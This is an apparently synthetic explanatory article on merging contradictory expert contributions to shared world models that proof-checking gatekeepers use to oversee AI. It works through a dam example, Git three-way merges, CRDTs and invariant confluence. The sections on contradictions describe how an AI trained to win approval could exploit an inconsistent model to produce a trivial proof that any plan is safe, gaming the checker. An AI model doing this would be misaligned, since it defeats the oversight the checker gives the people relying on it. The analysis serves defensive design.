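# Merging contradictory expert contributions to shared formal models used to oversee AI

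## Shared formal models and why contradictions in them are dangerous

Merging contradictory expert contributions means combining many people's edits to a formal model into one usable model when the edits cannot all be true. Database designers, encyclopedia editors and logicians have worked on versions of this problem for decades. It now matters in AI safety too, because some plans for overseeing AI systems depend on a formal model of the world that many experts write together. In these plans, a program checks each action an AI proposes against the model and blocks any action that isn't proven safe. The experts will disagree, so a person or a program has to decide what the merged model contains.

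Here, a contribution is one expert's edit to the shared model, which adds, changes or removes a fact, rule, number, causal link or definition. A merge combines several versions of a model into one. A conflict is a set of contributions that cannot all be included in one model without violating its constraints.

### How a checker uses a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) set out the general form of this kind of oversight, which has three parts. The world model formally describes how part of the world behaves, in enough detail to predict the consequences of an AI's actions. The specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable and at what level of risk. The safety checker, called the "verifier" in the paper, approves a plan only if a proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure, shows that the plan meets the specification relative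 to the world model.

Suppose an AI runs a reservoir and proposes to open the main gate fully at six in the evening. The world model predicts how much water will pass through the gate and how high the river will be two hours later. The specification might require that the chance of water reaching the nearest houses stay below one in a million. The AI submits a certificate, which is a proof detailed enough for a simple program to check line by line, and the program rejects the plan if any line fails. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, proposes this division of labour because such proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A powerful, untrusted AI can search for the proof, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

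Without a world model, a checker can only enforce rules about the AI's outputs, such as a limit on the gate's angle. But the angle matters only because of its effects. To enforce a rule against causing people to drown, the checker needs a model of how the gate affects the river and how the river affects the people who live beside it.

The resulting guarantee is only as reliable as that model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven to meet its specification over n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, this lower bound is about 0.90, so even with a flawless proof, the plan could fail nearly one time in ten.

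Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated for anyone to model adequately. The reply seems right, but it doesn't show that building an adequate model is practical, and it makes the quality of the written assumptions matter a great deal.

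### From one author to many

For a narrow machine, engineers can write the model by hand, as they have for some aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Broader tasks need more people. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposed a far more ambitious project. AI services would draft pieces of a world model and human experts would review them, roughly as programmers review one another's code. The name echoes Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, which had argued for open arrangements of people and AI systems in place of single opaque agents. Dalrymple's proposal included a version-control system, software that records successive edits to a shared work, to track who had reviewed each piece of the model and "where humans defer to each other and where they agree to disagree". The plan therefore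 allowed for disagreement, but the post left open how to settle a dispute about facts.

In April 2023, Kolly and Segerie published *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a plain-language account that Dalrymple proofread. They expected the plan to produce something more like a collection of world models than a single one, since many sciences have competing theories. They compared the version control to Git, the system most programmers use to combine their edits, and to Wikipedia's review procedures. Experts would build the model from small patches, each fully intelligible to one specialist. Small patches make review feasible, but they probably also make conflicts more common, because the engineer who writes the patch about the gate may never read the hydrologist's patch about the river.

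Kolly and Segerie worried that the plan had many parts that all had to work, and that its mathematics was so abstract that experts might struggle to verify anything written in it. Dalrymple thought the modelling would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but one commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post found this very implausible.

Dalrymple then took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. His 2024 thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme described a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits. Since the gatekeeper would treat its models as ground truth, human teams would have to audit them, and Dalrymple asked for a distributed version-control system for world models and specifications. "Distributed" means contributors edit separate copies, which the system later combines. The models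 would also need to connect across fields. A lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a power-grid model, so an epidemiologist and a grid engineer could contradict each other without touching the same file.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would therefore soon arrive anyway. ARIA abandoned its search for a dedicated machine-learning team and widened the toolkit to cover software and hardware verification, auditable multi-agent systems and more informal knowledge. It also cut all but a few of the theory teams from the main project, according to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a mathematics blog post by an outside observer.

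In May 2026, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, published a second thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million originally meant for machine learning into tooling. She judged timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and made societal resilience the goal instead, with cybersecurity as the first application. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical infrastructure, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, which puts the total budget at £59 million.

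The parts relevant to merging remain. Ammann still wants world models, specifications and certificates, kept in a store that supports branching and merging, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page still describes languages in which teams of humans, and later AI systems, will define world models. The main change is that Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users. Each would edit its own copy, and they could produce contradictions much faster than human experts would. Water operations are still on her list of possible applications, so a dam is a fair test case.

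### A dam and three experts

The operators of a reservoir want to know whether they may release water quickly before a storm. The shared model has room for three claims:

- g: the gate holds.
- s: the spillway is clear.
- r: a fast release is safe.

The model also has one integrity constraint, a condition that every acceptable version must satisfy: r holds exactly when g and s both hold. Three experts contribute the following, where 1 means true and 0 means false.

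| Expert | g | s | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the order g, s, r, A's version is (1,1,1), B's is (1,0,0) and C's is (0,1,0). Each is coherent on its own. Four of the eight possible assignments meet the constraint. Of these, only (0,0,0), where the gate and the spillway have both failed, has no supporter. B and C agree that a fast release is unsafe, but B trusts the gate and thinks the spillway is blocked, while C trusts the spillway and thinks the gate will give way.

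### How one contradiction proves everything

The laziest merge keeps every contribution. The pooled model then contains g, from A and B, and not-g, from C. Let p stand for any statement whatever, for instance "opening every gate at midnight is safe". Classical logic allows this proof:

1. g. (A and B contributed it.)
2. not-g. (C contributed it.)
3. g or p. (This follows from line 1, because "g or anything" is true whenever g is.)
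4. p. (This follows from lines 2 and 3: at least one of g and p is true, and g isn't, so p is.)

The same four lines work for any p, so they can also prove "opening every gate at midnight is unsafe". But the checker only tests whether the certificate it is given is valid, and an AI trained to get plans approved will submit the certificate for safety. Some logics, called paraconsistent, reject the step to line 4, which means giving up a rule that ordinary reasoning uses all the time.

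A checker that examines possible states instead of reading proofs has the same weakness. It approves a plan if the plan is safe in every state the model allows. The pooled contributions rule out all eight assignments, so there is no state in which the plan fails, and the checker approves it. Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. If one expert puts the chance that the gate holds at exactly 0.9 and another at exactly 0.2, no probability distribution satisfies both, so the requirement "the risk of flooding is below one in a million under every distribution the model allows" is trivially met.

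Two edits can produce a contradiction even if they have no symbol in common. Suppose a merge takes only r from A and only not-g from C. A program that looked for edits to the same claim would find nothing wrong. But under the constraint, r requires g, so g follows and the earlier four lines still apply. With three claims, a computer can check consistency by trying all eight assignments. With n claims there are 2ⁿ assignments, but modern solvers can often handle the problem in practice. For models in first-order logic, a richer language that can express "for all" and "there exists", no procedure settles consistency in every case. A contradiction in a large model could go unnoticed for years.

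An AI that searches for proofs might find a contradiction sooner. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple argued that a trusted proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to "reward hack" (to score well on without doing the task) than ordinary software tests, since a proof has to cover all cases. This advantage depends on the axioms. Ammann says a stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", and expert contributions are among those axioms. If two of them contradict each other, the easiest certificate to produce for any plan, however hard the plan would be to verify honestly, is the contradiction plus two more lines. A system under pressure to produce certificates seems likely to find this proof, and a checker working as designed would accept it.

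### A consistent model can still be false

Now suppose the merge keeps only A's version, and C was right about the gate. The resulting model, (1,1,1), is consistent but wrong about the gate, so the checker proves that a fast release is safe. The operators go ahead, the gate gives way and the valley floods.

The two failures differ in how far they spread. A's false model supports the fast release and anything else that follows from the mistake about g, but not every plan. If it also contains the correct level at which the river covers a road, the checker will still reject plans that flood that road while people are using it. The (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation also makes sense for such a model, because its predictions are definite and can be wrong at some rate. Data can also expose the error. Dalrymple and Ammann both plan for run-time monitoring, which compares incoming observations with the model,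 and a sensor on the gate could show that g is false. A contradictory model implies every prediction and its negation, so operators can't learn anything by comparing it with the data.

Consistency is also easy to achieve. We could delete everyone's edits except A's, or delete all three experts' edits and keep only the constraint. The second option leaves a model that allows four states, three of them with r false, and nobody can use it to prove that a fast release is safe. For scientific models in fields such as climate and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness. That is probably a realistic view of what proofs can establish in those fields, but it means that accuracy depends entirely on the experts and on how their contributions are combined.

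### What a merge should provide

Six properties seem worth asking for, and methods of merging differ mostly in which of them they sacrifice.

- Consistency. The merged model should allow at least one state of the world. Failing that, the system has to keep the contradiction away from the checker.
- Accuracy. If B inspected the spillway this morning and A is relying on last year's survey, the merged model should contain B's answer on s.
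- Traceability. This requires provenance, the record of who contributed what, when and on what evidence. If the gate turns out to be cracked, the operators must find every approval that relied on g and withdraw it. Ammann wants the system to preserve even dead ends for the record.
- Resistance to manipulation. A company that sells the dam's electricity may want r in the model whatever the state of the gate. Under the merge that keeps everything, it would not even have to argue for r: adding the negation of any claim already in the model unlocks every plan.
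- Speed. A storm may leave the operators a few hours, and AI agents may submit edits by the thousand. Ammann asks for incremental checking, so that one new fact doesn't force the system to re-check the whole database.
- Caution about harm. Wrongly approving a fast release can kill people, while wrongly refusing one often costs only water or money. Often, but not always: if the operators hold back before a big enough storm, the reservoir may spill over the top of the dam. Dalrymple's sample specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing, which makes inaction the baseline. Whether to act while the experts still disagree is a further question, separate from what the model should contain.

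These properties conflict. The storm may leave too little time to weigh B's inspection against A's survey. Giving every expert a veto over r is cautious, but it lets one dishonest expert block every release by reporting a cracked gate.

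## How version control detects conflicts between edits

A person or a program has to detect a disagreement before anyone can settle it. Software teams leave most of that work to version control, and the plans for shared world models draw heavily on it. Version control detects some kinds of conflict much better than others.

| Kind of conflict | Dam example | What can detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
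| Overlapping text | Two experts rewrite the same line about the gate | A comparison of the texts |
| Broken structure | One expert deletes the spillway while another adds a rule that mentions it | A compiler or type checker |
| Logical contradiction | The merged model has g and s true but r false | A solver, if someone has written down the constraint |
| Different numbers | One expert puts the gate's capacity at 400 cubic metres a second, another at 550 | A comparison of values, if both experts attached them to the same quantity |
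| Different meanings | "Clear" means free of debris to one expert, and free of debris and ice to another | Usually only a conversation |
| Different views of acceptable risk | One expert accepts a one-in-a-million chance of flooding houses, another one in ten thousand | A comparison of the specifications |

Differences in meaning can create a false conflict or hide a real one. If the spillway is icy but free of debris, B can call it blocked and C can call it clear, and both can be telling the truth. Two experts who both write s = 1 may also mean different things by it, and comparing their files won't reveal the difference.

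A disagreement about acceptable risk concerns the specification, not the world model, so better measurements of the gate won't settle it. Ammann treats the level of acceptable risk as a choice that the people it affects must see as legitimate, and wants both deliberation among them and formulas for combining their preferences.

### Three-way merging

A diff is a list of the differences between two versions of a file, usually the lines that someone added or removed. A diff between B's copy and C's copy shows that they disagree about the spillway, but not which of them changed the earlier text. Merge tools therefore also look at the base, the nearest earlier version from which both copies descend. Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, give the rules for each place where someone has made a change:

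- If both copies have the same text, use it.
- If only one copy differs from the base, use that copy's text.
- If both copies differ from the base and from each other, report a conflict.

Git applies these rules line by line. Suppose each of the three claims about the dam has its own file, and Git merges B's version with C's and then adds A's. The result depends entirely on the base:

| Base (g, s, r) | B merged with C | After adding A |
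| --- | --- | --- |
| (1,1,1) | (0,0,0) | (0,0,0) |
| (0,0,0) | (1,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
| No earlier version | Conflicts on g and s; r = 0 | Conflicts on g, s and r |

If the base model said that everything was fine, then B changed s and r, and C changed g and r. Git accepts all of these changes without reporting a conflict, and the merged model is the one coherent state that none of the experts believes. A's version is identical to the base, so the merge is the same as if A had never opened the file, even though A judged that the gate holds.

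The outcome is worse if everything was marked as failed in the old model. B changed only g and C changed only s, so their merge is (1,1,0), which violates the constraint, but Git still reports no conflict. Merging the version from A, the only expert who changed r, then gives (1,1,1), which is consistent but approves a fast release that two of the three experts reject.

The merge rules give a changed line priority over an unchanged one. This makes sense for code, because an unchanged line usually means that the programmer was working on other parts. But an expert who checks a claim and leaves it unchanged has provided evidence for it, so a store for world models probably needs to record confirmations as well as edits.

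Line-based merging also reports conflicts between compatible edits. In one of Schesch and colleagues' examples, one programmer renames the variable n to n_people while another changes its value. Both edits fall on the same line, so Git stops and leaves the conflict for a person to resolve. About one in eight conflicts in the researchers' data came from white space alone.

The opposite mistake, missing a real conflict, is more dangerous. For example, one programmer renames the function mult to multiply, and another adds a call to mult elsewhere. Git merges the two edits cleanly, but the program fails because mult no longer exists. Earlier studies reviewed in *Combining Example-Based and Rule-Based Program Transformations to Resolve Build Conflicts* (2025) found that most build conflicts, in which a clean merge won't compile, occur because one branch removes or changes a declaration that the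 other still uses. A world model would have the same problem if a hydrologist renamed a river gauge while an engineer was writing a rule that used the old name.

### How often clean merges are wrong

Brun, Holmes and colleagues replayed historical merges from nine open-source projects in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011) and a longer account, *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (2013). Three of the projects (Git itself, the Perl5 language and the Voldemort storage system) had test suites they could run. In those three, 1,428 of 1,694 merges had no textual conflict, but 133 of the 1,428 (9%) then failed to build or failed a test. The rate ranged from 5% for Git to 34% for Perl5.

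Schesch and colleagues used a stricter design. From 42,092 Java repositories, they kept only merges in which both parent versions passed their own tests, so a later failure almost certainly came from the merge. Of 5,983 such merges, Git completed 46% correctly, left 51% as conflicts for a person to resolve, and completed 3% incorrectly without warning. Of the 2,905 merges Git completed without reporting a conflict, 157 (about 5%) were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because in a sample of 100 projects the tests exercised only 53% of the code on average.

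Tools that understand more of a program's structure don't automatically do better. Spork, which parses Java code into a tree before merging, got 54% right, but it also got 11% wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on k, the cost of a wrong merge divided by the cost of resolving a conflict by hand. A tool saves effort only if

conflicts + k × wrong merges < total merges.

Spork does worse than merging everything by hand once k, the harm of a wrong merge relative to that of a reported conflict, exceeds about 6. For Git, the threshold is about 18. For a dam, a conflict might take the experts an afternoon to resolve and a wrong merge might drown people, so k is far above 18, and by this measure the operators should merge everything by hand rather than trust Git alone. The formula favors merging by hand because it assumes that people never make mistakes when they merge, and Schesch and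 colleagues attribute some of Spork's errors to bugs that a better implementation could avoid. Even so, a merge tool for safety models should report more conflicts than programmers would tolerate.

AI agents already produce many conflicts. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) replayed merges between 716 pairs of pull requests (proposed sets of edits) that AI agents had open at the same time. About 20% of the pairs conflicted when the same kind of agent had written both, and 42% when different kinds had. A later paper by the same researchers, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared both kinds of pair within 60 repositories and found a smaller gap, 28% against 43%, which could be due to chance.

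They also found that 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs had no edited files in common, apparently because the agents had started from different versions of the project. Comparing lists of edited files is therefore a poor way to tell whose edits conflict. Since replaying a merge typically took a fiftieth of a second, Subramanian and colleagues recommend checking every pair rather than predicting which ones will conflict.

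All of these figures for AI agents cover only conflicts in the text. To find deeper conflicts, someone has to run the merged result. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, merges both agents' work and runs both features' tests on the combined program. Experts could do the same for a world model. C might attach the test "with the gate cracked, a fast release must come out unsafe", and every later merge would have to pass it.

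### Are Git and lockfiles enough?

In the mailing-list thread *version controlling worldmodels in safeguarded AI*, Dougherty (2024) asked why Dalrymple's programme needed anything new, since programmers already have Git and lockfiles. A lockfile records the exact version of every component a project uses, including the components that those components use. Conflicts can still arise when one package needs a version of some component above 15 and another needs one below 14. The packaging system Nix avoids this by letting each package keep its own copy, and it also lets a user force two packages to share one. Dougherty thought this might be enough.

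Separate copies are usually harmless in ordinary software, but in a world model they could conceal a contradiction. For example, the flood model might use a copy of the gate file in which g is true while the power-supply model uses a copy in which g is false, and nobody would find out until a plan depended on both.

Dougherty also relayed an objection from QURI, a group that builds forecasting tools, about models that read live data. If a river gauge reports every second, a saved version of the model doesn't show which reading a prediction used, so nobody can reproduce the prediction or undo the effect of a faulty sensor.

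Owen Lynch of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, hoped the programme would start with Nix but saw two limits. Line-based diffs may not correspond to anything meaningful in a model, where the natural changes are the "creation and deletion of entities/laws". He also wanted to track individual parts of a model, much as the programming language Unison tracks individual functions. Dougherty accepted this but thought plain tools were good enough for a first prototype. Lynch agreed, but warned that version control would burden the whole programme if the theory wasn't ready by the second or third prototype.

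Dalrymple agreed with Lynch about structure, but doubted that his programme would need the most advanced kind of merging, which would recognise when two differently written edits are equivalent.

Dougherty was more interested in what he called "quantitative diffs", and nobody in the thread had a full answer. A reviewer with limited time needs to know which edits change the predictions. Changing the gate's capacity from 400 to 500 alters only one character but might reverse every flood prediction, while renaming a variable might change a thousand lines without affecting any prediction.

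### Structured diffs

The Topos Institute's *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) describes an editor for scientific diagrams, built by the institute's researchers, whose saved files were hopeless to manage in Git because resolving a conflict required close knowledge of the editor's internal format. The researchers wanted a history with entries such as "Eve changed this constant from 3.0 to 5.0", together with her reason and a link to the laboratory log. Their collaborative modelling tool, CatColab, is a step in this direction.

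In the 2024 thread, Dalrymple suggested storing models as ACSets, which are roughly databases whose entries can point to one another, and representing a diff as a span. A span has a middle, which contains whatever the old and new versions share, and two legs, which map the middle into each version. Suppose the old model contains "the gate holds", "the spillway is clear" and "a fast release is safe". B's edit keeps only "the gate holds", which becomes the middle. B's deletions are the two statements that the leg into the old version does not reach, and B's additions are the two that the leg into the new version does not reach, "the spillway is blocked" and "a fast release is unsafe".

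This representation makes broken structure easy to detect. If B deletes the spillway and C attaches a debris sensor to it, the sensor's pointer has no target, and a program can report the missing target without any information about dams.

*A Categorical Theory of Patches* (Mimram and Di Giusto, 2013), which the Topos Institute cites, defines the merge of two edits as their pushout. This is the smallest version that incorporates both edits and treats only what they inherited from the base as shared. If B adds a river gauge and C adds a siren, the pushout has both.

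Some pushouts don't exist. If B and C insert different lines at the same point in a text file, there is no reason to prefer either order, so no ordinary file is the pushout. Mimram and Di Giusto extended the definition of a file to allow lines with no fixed order. A conflict is then a valid state of the file, which people can store and edit like any other. The pushout definition also makes the result independent of the order in which a system combines several people's edits.

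None of this solves the problem in the dam example. Starting from the optimistic base, merging B's and C's edits applies all their deletions and additions, which again gives (0,0,0), meaning a failed gate, a blocked spillway and an unsafe release. The pushout is the right way to combine two edits, but it doesn't settle B and C's disagreement about the state of the dam.

Designing a diff by hand for every kind of model would be slow. The Topos Institute's 2024 post proposed using type theory to derive diffs automatically. In type theory, every piece of data has a type that fixes its form, and some type theories have "bridge types", whose elements relate one item of a given type to another. A bridge from the old model to the new one would be interpreted as a patch. For example, if a gate's record consists of an angle and a capacity, a patch to the record would consist of a patch to the angle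 and a patch to the capacity, and the computer could derive this from the type alone. The theory was still unfinished in 2024, and the post's author planned to develop it with the mathematician David Jaz Myers.

### Proof-checked writes and Geolog

Ammann's 2026 thesis turned these ideas into requirements. Merges should operate on structured objects, and a conflict should "identify the violated constraint, not just a textual diff". The store should also be able to require that each new entry come with a proof that the constraints still hold. Checking a database's constraints would then be the same operation as checking a proof.

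This would catch one of the bad merges above. When B's and C's edits to the pessimistic base produce (1,1,0), the store would reject the result and report the rule it breaks, which links r to g and s. The experts would know which three claims to discuss, but not which is wrong. The store would accept the merge to (0,0,0) because it breaks no rule.

Contributors edit separate copies, or replicas, so B's version and C's version would each pass a check at the moment of writing. The store therefore has to check again when it merges the replicas.

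The software for this is at an early stage. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) described Geolog as a project within ARIA's programme with "ambitious goals" and "some controversial theses". The prototype *Geolog* (2026), which appears from its name and contents to be part of this project, was public by February. Users define a theory with axioms and then enter facts. The program checks the axioms automatically and can derive whatever follows. It has commands to commit changes and view their history, but its documentation lists none for merging. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, wrote nearly all of the prototype.

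The prototype uses geometric logic, whose axioms have the form "if these facts hold, then so do those". In such a language, the simplest way to deny a claim is to leave it out, so B would enter g, C would enter s, and neither would enter r. If a merge feature were added later and simply pooled their facts, the program would apply the rule that g and s imply r and conclude that a fast release is safe, even though both experts reject the release. The modeller can prevent this by making "the spillway is blocked" a separate fact and adding a rule that a spillway can't be both clear and blocked. The pooled facts would then break that rule, and the program could report the violation.

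### What a proof checker can settle

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude showed that proof checking can keep a very large body of contributions consistent. They took eleven days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof contains 29,511 theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the work.

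The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They also duplicated one another's work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026). The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University. Each contribution was a "card", which held a single theorem statement in a shared dependency graph, along with a proof once the platform had accepted one. The platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, so an agent could build on a statement while another was still trying to prove it.

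This arrangement avoids most textual conflicts, but the combined result still needs to be checked. The platform verified each card only against the statements it relied on, so two theorems could in principle depend on each other and both pass. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled everything elsewhere, matched each proof to its card, and confirmed that no dependencies were circular and that nothing relied on axioms beyond the three that are standard in Lean, the proof language. They estimated that loading the result into a single Lean environment would take about another week because of duplicates.

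The agents also reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued for. The checker would never have accepted a proof of that lemma, but without the second review the agents could have wasted days looking for one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Anthropic that he expects tools built on proof-checking techniques to root out errors in existing mathematics too.

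A dispute about a lemma is easier to settle than one about a dam, because everyone accepted the same three axioms at the start and a proof or counterexample ends the argument. "The gate holds" isn't a theorem, so an expert would have to add it as a fourth axiom, and C would add its negation as a fifth. Lean would accept both, and anyone could then use the contradiction to prove any statement.

But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. For a world model, that list would contain each expert claim behind an approval, so the operators could find every approval that relied on g.

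## Replicated data types: agreement without coordination

When two edits overlap, Git stops and waits for a person to choose, whereas conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) merge the edits by a fixed rule. Each contributor edits a separate replica, even with no network connection, and software merges the replicas later. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro, 2018) defines a CRDT by two properties: contributors can change any replica without coordinating with the others (that is, without waiting for a message from them), and any two replicas that have received the same updates reach the same state.

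Teams in ARIA's programme are building shared modelling tools on CRDTs, so it matters what this guarantee covers.

### How replicas reach the same state

In a state-based CRDT, replicas send one another their whole state, and the receiver merges it with its own. The merge operation, written ⊔ and also called the join, must obey three laws:

- x ⊔ y = y ⊔ x (commutative), so it doesn't matter whose state comes first.
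- (x ⊔ y) ⊔ z = x ⊔ (y ⊔ z) (associative), so it doesn't matter which replicas merge first.
- x ⊔ x = x (idempotent), so a message that arrives twice does no harm.

A set of states with such an operation is called a join-semilattice. The operation also orders the states, with x ≤ y when x ⊔ y = y, meaning y already includes everything in x. Merging two states gives the lowest state that is at or above both. The simplest example is a set that people can only add to, merged by union. If one replica contains {g} and another {s}, both end up with {g, s}, whatever order the messages arrive in.

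These laws govern merges but not the edits people make between them. *CRDTs #4* (Joseph Hellerstein, 2025) shows what can go wrong, using an abstract example that also applies to the dam. Suppose the model stores g as a single bit and the merge takes the larger of two bits, which satisfies all three laws. An engineer's replica has g = 1 and a colleague's has g = 0. The engineer finds a crack and sets g to 0. If her replica had already sent out its old value, both replicas end at 1 after the next merge. If she made the change before sending anything, both end at 0. The replicas agree either way, but in the first case the report of the crack is lost.

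Every edit must also move the state up the order, so that the outcome depends only on the edits and not on their timing. A CRDT must therefore record a retraction as something new, such as a later timestamp or a note that cancels an earlier claim.

### What each policy assumes about the contributors

A last-writer-wins register stores one value with a timestamp, and the merge keeps whichever value has the later timestamp. *Real-time Collaborative Multi-Level Modeling by Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types* (David and Syriani, 2022) uses this policy in a framework for editing engineering models. In its example, x starts at 10 and one user sets it to 15 and then to 20, but the second update reaches the other replica first. That replica accepts 20 and ignores the 15 when it arrives, because the 15 has an older timestamp.

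This works well when one person corrects herself. When three experts disagree, the merge keeps whichever value has the latest timestamp. If A saves last, the merged model is (1,1,1) and a fast release is safe. If C saves last, it is (0,1,0) and a fast release is unsafe. Each register has its own timestamp, so the merge can also combine values from different experts. If B's value for g is later than C's, and C's value for s is later than B's, their edits merge to (1,1,0), which violates the constraint. If a contributor's clock runs fast, by accident or on purpose, that contributor's values always override the others'.

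The policy assumes that the later writer knew about the earlier value and meant to replace it. David and Syriani count it as preserving users' intentions. Kleppmann and Beresford reject it in *A Conflict-Free Replicated JSON Datatype* (2016) because it discards somebody's work. For a world model they seem to be right, since the discarded value might be the only evidence that the spillway is blocked. David and Syriani do note that a replica can keep outdated values, though this uses more storage and makes it slower.

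An add-wins set treats the model as a set of claims that hold. If one expert adds a claim while another deletes it, the claim stays. *A Datalog Framework for Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types* (Yanakieva, Bieniusa and Dumbrava, 2026) defines a claim as being in the set if and only if at least one addition of it has not been observed by any deletion. A deletion "observes" an addition if the addition had reached the deleter's replica by the time of the deletion. The paper also defines a delete-wins set, in which any deletion keeps the claim out permanently.

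Suppose the dam model starts as {g, s, r}. B deletes s and r, C deletes g and r, and A checks everything and adds all three again. Under add-wins, the merged model is {g, s, r}, so a fast release is safe. Under delete-wins, the model is empty, which means the gate and the spillway have both failed. If A had been just as confident but had left the claims alone, add-wins would also have given the empty model.

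Add-wins is reasonable when people who delete a claim mean to remove only what they have seen, and when losing a claim is worse than keeping a stale one, as with a shopping list. For a claim like "the gate holds", keeping a stale claim is more dangerous than losing one, so delete-wins is more cautious. If the experts had instead recorded hazards, such as "the gate is cracked", add-wins would be more cautious. Yanakieva and colleagues warn that such policies "are not neutral".

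A multi-value register keeps every value that people wrote without knowing of one another's edits. Kleppmann and Beresford call it "hardly an impressive CRDT" because it doesn't resolve anything, and use it for values that no program can sensibly combine. The design assumes that the writers disagree and that none meant to overrule the others, which is true of A, B and C. After their edits merge, g, s and r each hold both 0 and 1. A program that picks one value from each register can then assemble any of eight models, four of which violate the constraint. Lazy merging and the *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) also leave conflicts open, but with more support for resolving them later.

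### Replicas can agree on an invalid model

Convergence means that all replicas end up in the same state, not that the state is valid, let alone true. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the memories of AI agents, includes an experiment that tests only convergence. The researchers split a network in two, and each side applied a different ruling to the same claim, giving it a different status. After the two sides reconnected, the nodes returned to a single status in all 30 trials, regardless of the order in which the rulings arrived. This is good evidence of agreement, but the result would have been the same if the shared status had been wrong.

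Kleppmann and Beresford describe a merge that produces nonsense when one user deletes an item from a to-do list while another marks it as done. Their algorithm tries to preserve both users' input, so the merged list contains a finished item with no title. In a dam model, one engineer might delete a retired gate while another corrects its capacity, and the merged model would then contain a gate with no name but a capacity of 400 cubic metres a second.

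David and Syriani's framework keeps the stored data consistent across replicas but deliberately lets a model break the rules of its modelling language. It allows this because people often reach a valid model through invalid steps, such as creating an element before linking it to anything. That makes sense for an editor, as long as the safety checker never reads the intermediate steps.

### When valid edits stay valid after merging

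Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014), in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, worked out exactly when a system can keep its data valid without coordination. Take any two valid states that developed from a common ancestor through permitted edits and merges, with every state along the way also valid. If the merge of two such states is always valid, the edits are invariant confluent. Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can have all four of the following properties if and only if its edits are invariant confluent:

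- Every replica is valid at all times.
- Every replica accepts any edit that keeps its own copy valid.
- Replicas that can communicate eventually contain the same data.
- No edit has to wait for another replica.

To prove the "if" direction, suppose the edits are invariant confluent. Each replica tests an edit against its own copy, accepts it if the result is valid, and refuses it otherwise. Replicas merge whenever they can. No accepted edit makes a copy invalid and, by assumption, no merge does either, so the system has all four properties.

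For the "only if" direction, suppose the edits aren't invariant confluent. Then two valid states with a common ancestor have an invalid merge. Suppose two replicas start from that ancestor, lose their connection, and each receive the edits that lead to a different one of those states. Neither replica can detect whether the other is idle or receiving conflicting edits. Each must accept its own edits, since they are valid locally and it can't wait to communicate with the other. When the connection returns, the replicas have to merge, and the result is invalid. No implementation can therefore have all four properties.

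In the dam example, the model starts at (0,0,0). One expert repairs the gate, giving (1,0,0), and another clears the spillway, giving (0,1,0). Both states are valid, because a fast release remains unsafe while either part is not working. Merging register by register combines the new g, the new s and the unchanged r into (1,1,0), which violates the constraint. Git's three-way merge produced the same invalid model from the same starting point, and the theorem shows that the fault isn't specific to Git.

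Operators who look only at r in this merged model will hold back water that they could have released. (A proof checker that also has the constraint as an axiom could prove anything from the merged model.) Other merges are dangerous. Suppose the dam has two gates and at least one must be usable at all times. One engineer closes the north gate for maintenance after confirming on her replica that the south gate is open. A colleague who is offline closes the south gate after checking that the north one is open. Both edits are valid, but the merged model has no usable gate, and if the crews have already started work, the dam has none either. Bailis and colleagues give a harmless example in which two people each delete a different user from a database that must always have at least one.

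Changing the merge rule so that 0 always beats 1 would help with the three-claim model, because any two valid states would then have a valid merge. For example, (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) would merge to (0,0,0). But a repair that changed a 0 to a 1 wouldn't last, because merging with any replica that missed the repair would bring the 0 back. The new rule also wouldn't prevent the two engineers from closing both gates.

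A better design stores only g and s and computes r from them. The two repairs then merge to (1,1,1), which is valid and, if both repairs happened, true. Database researchers call a stored result that is recomputed after every change a materialised view, and Bailis and colleagues show that maintaining one is invariant confluent.

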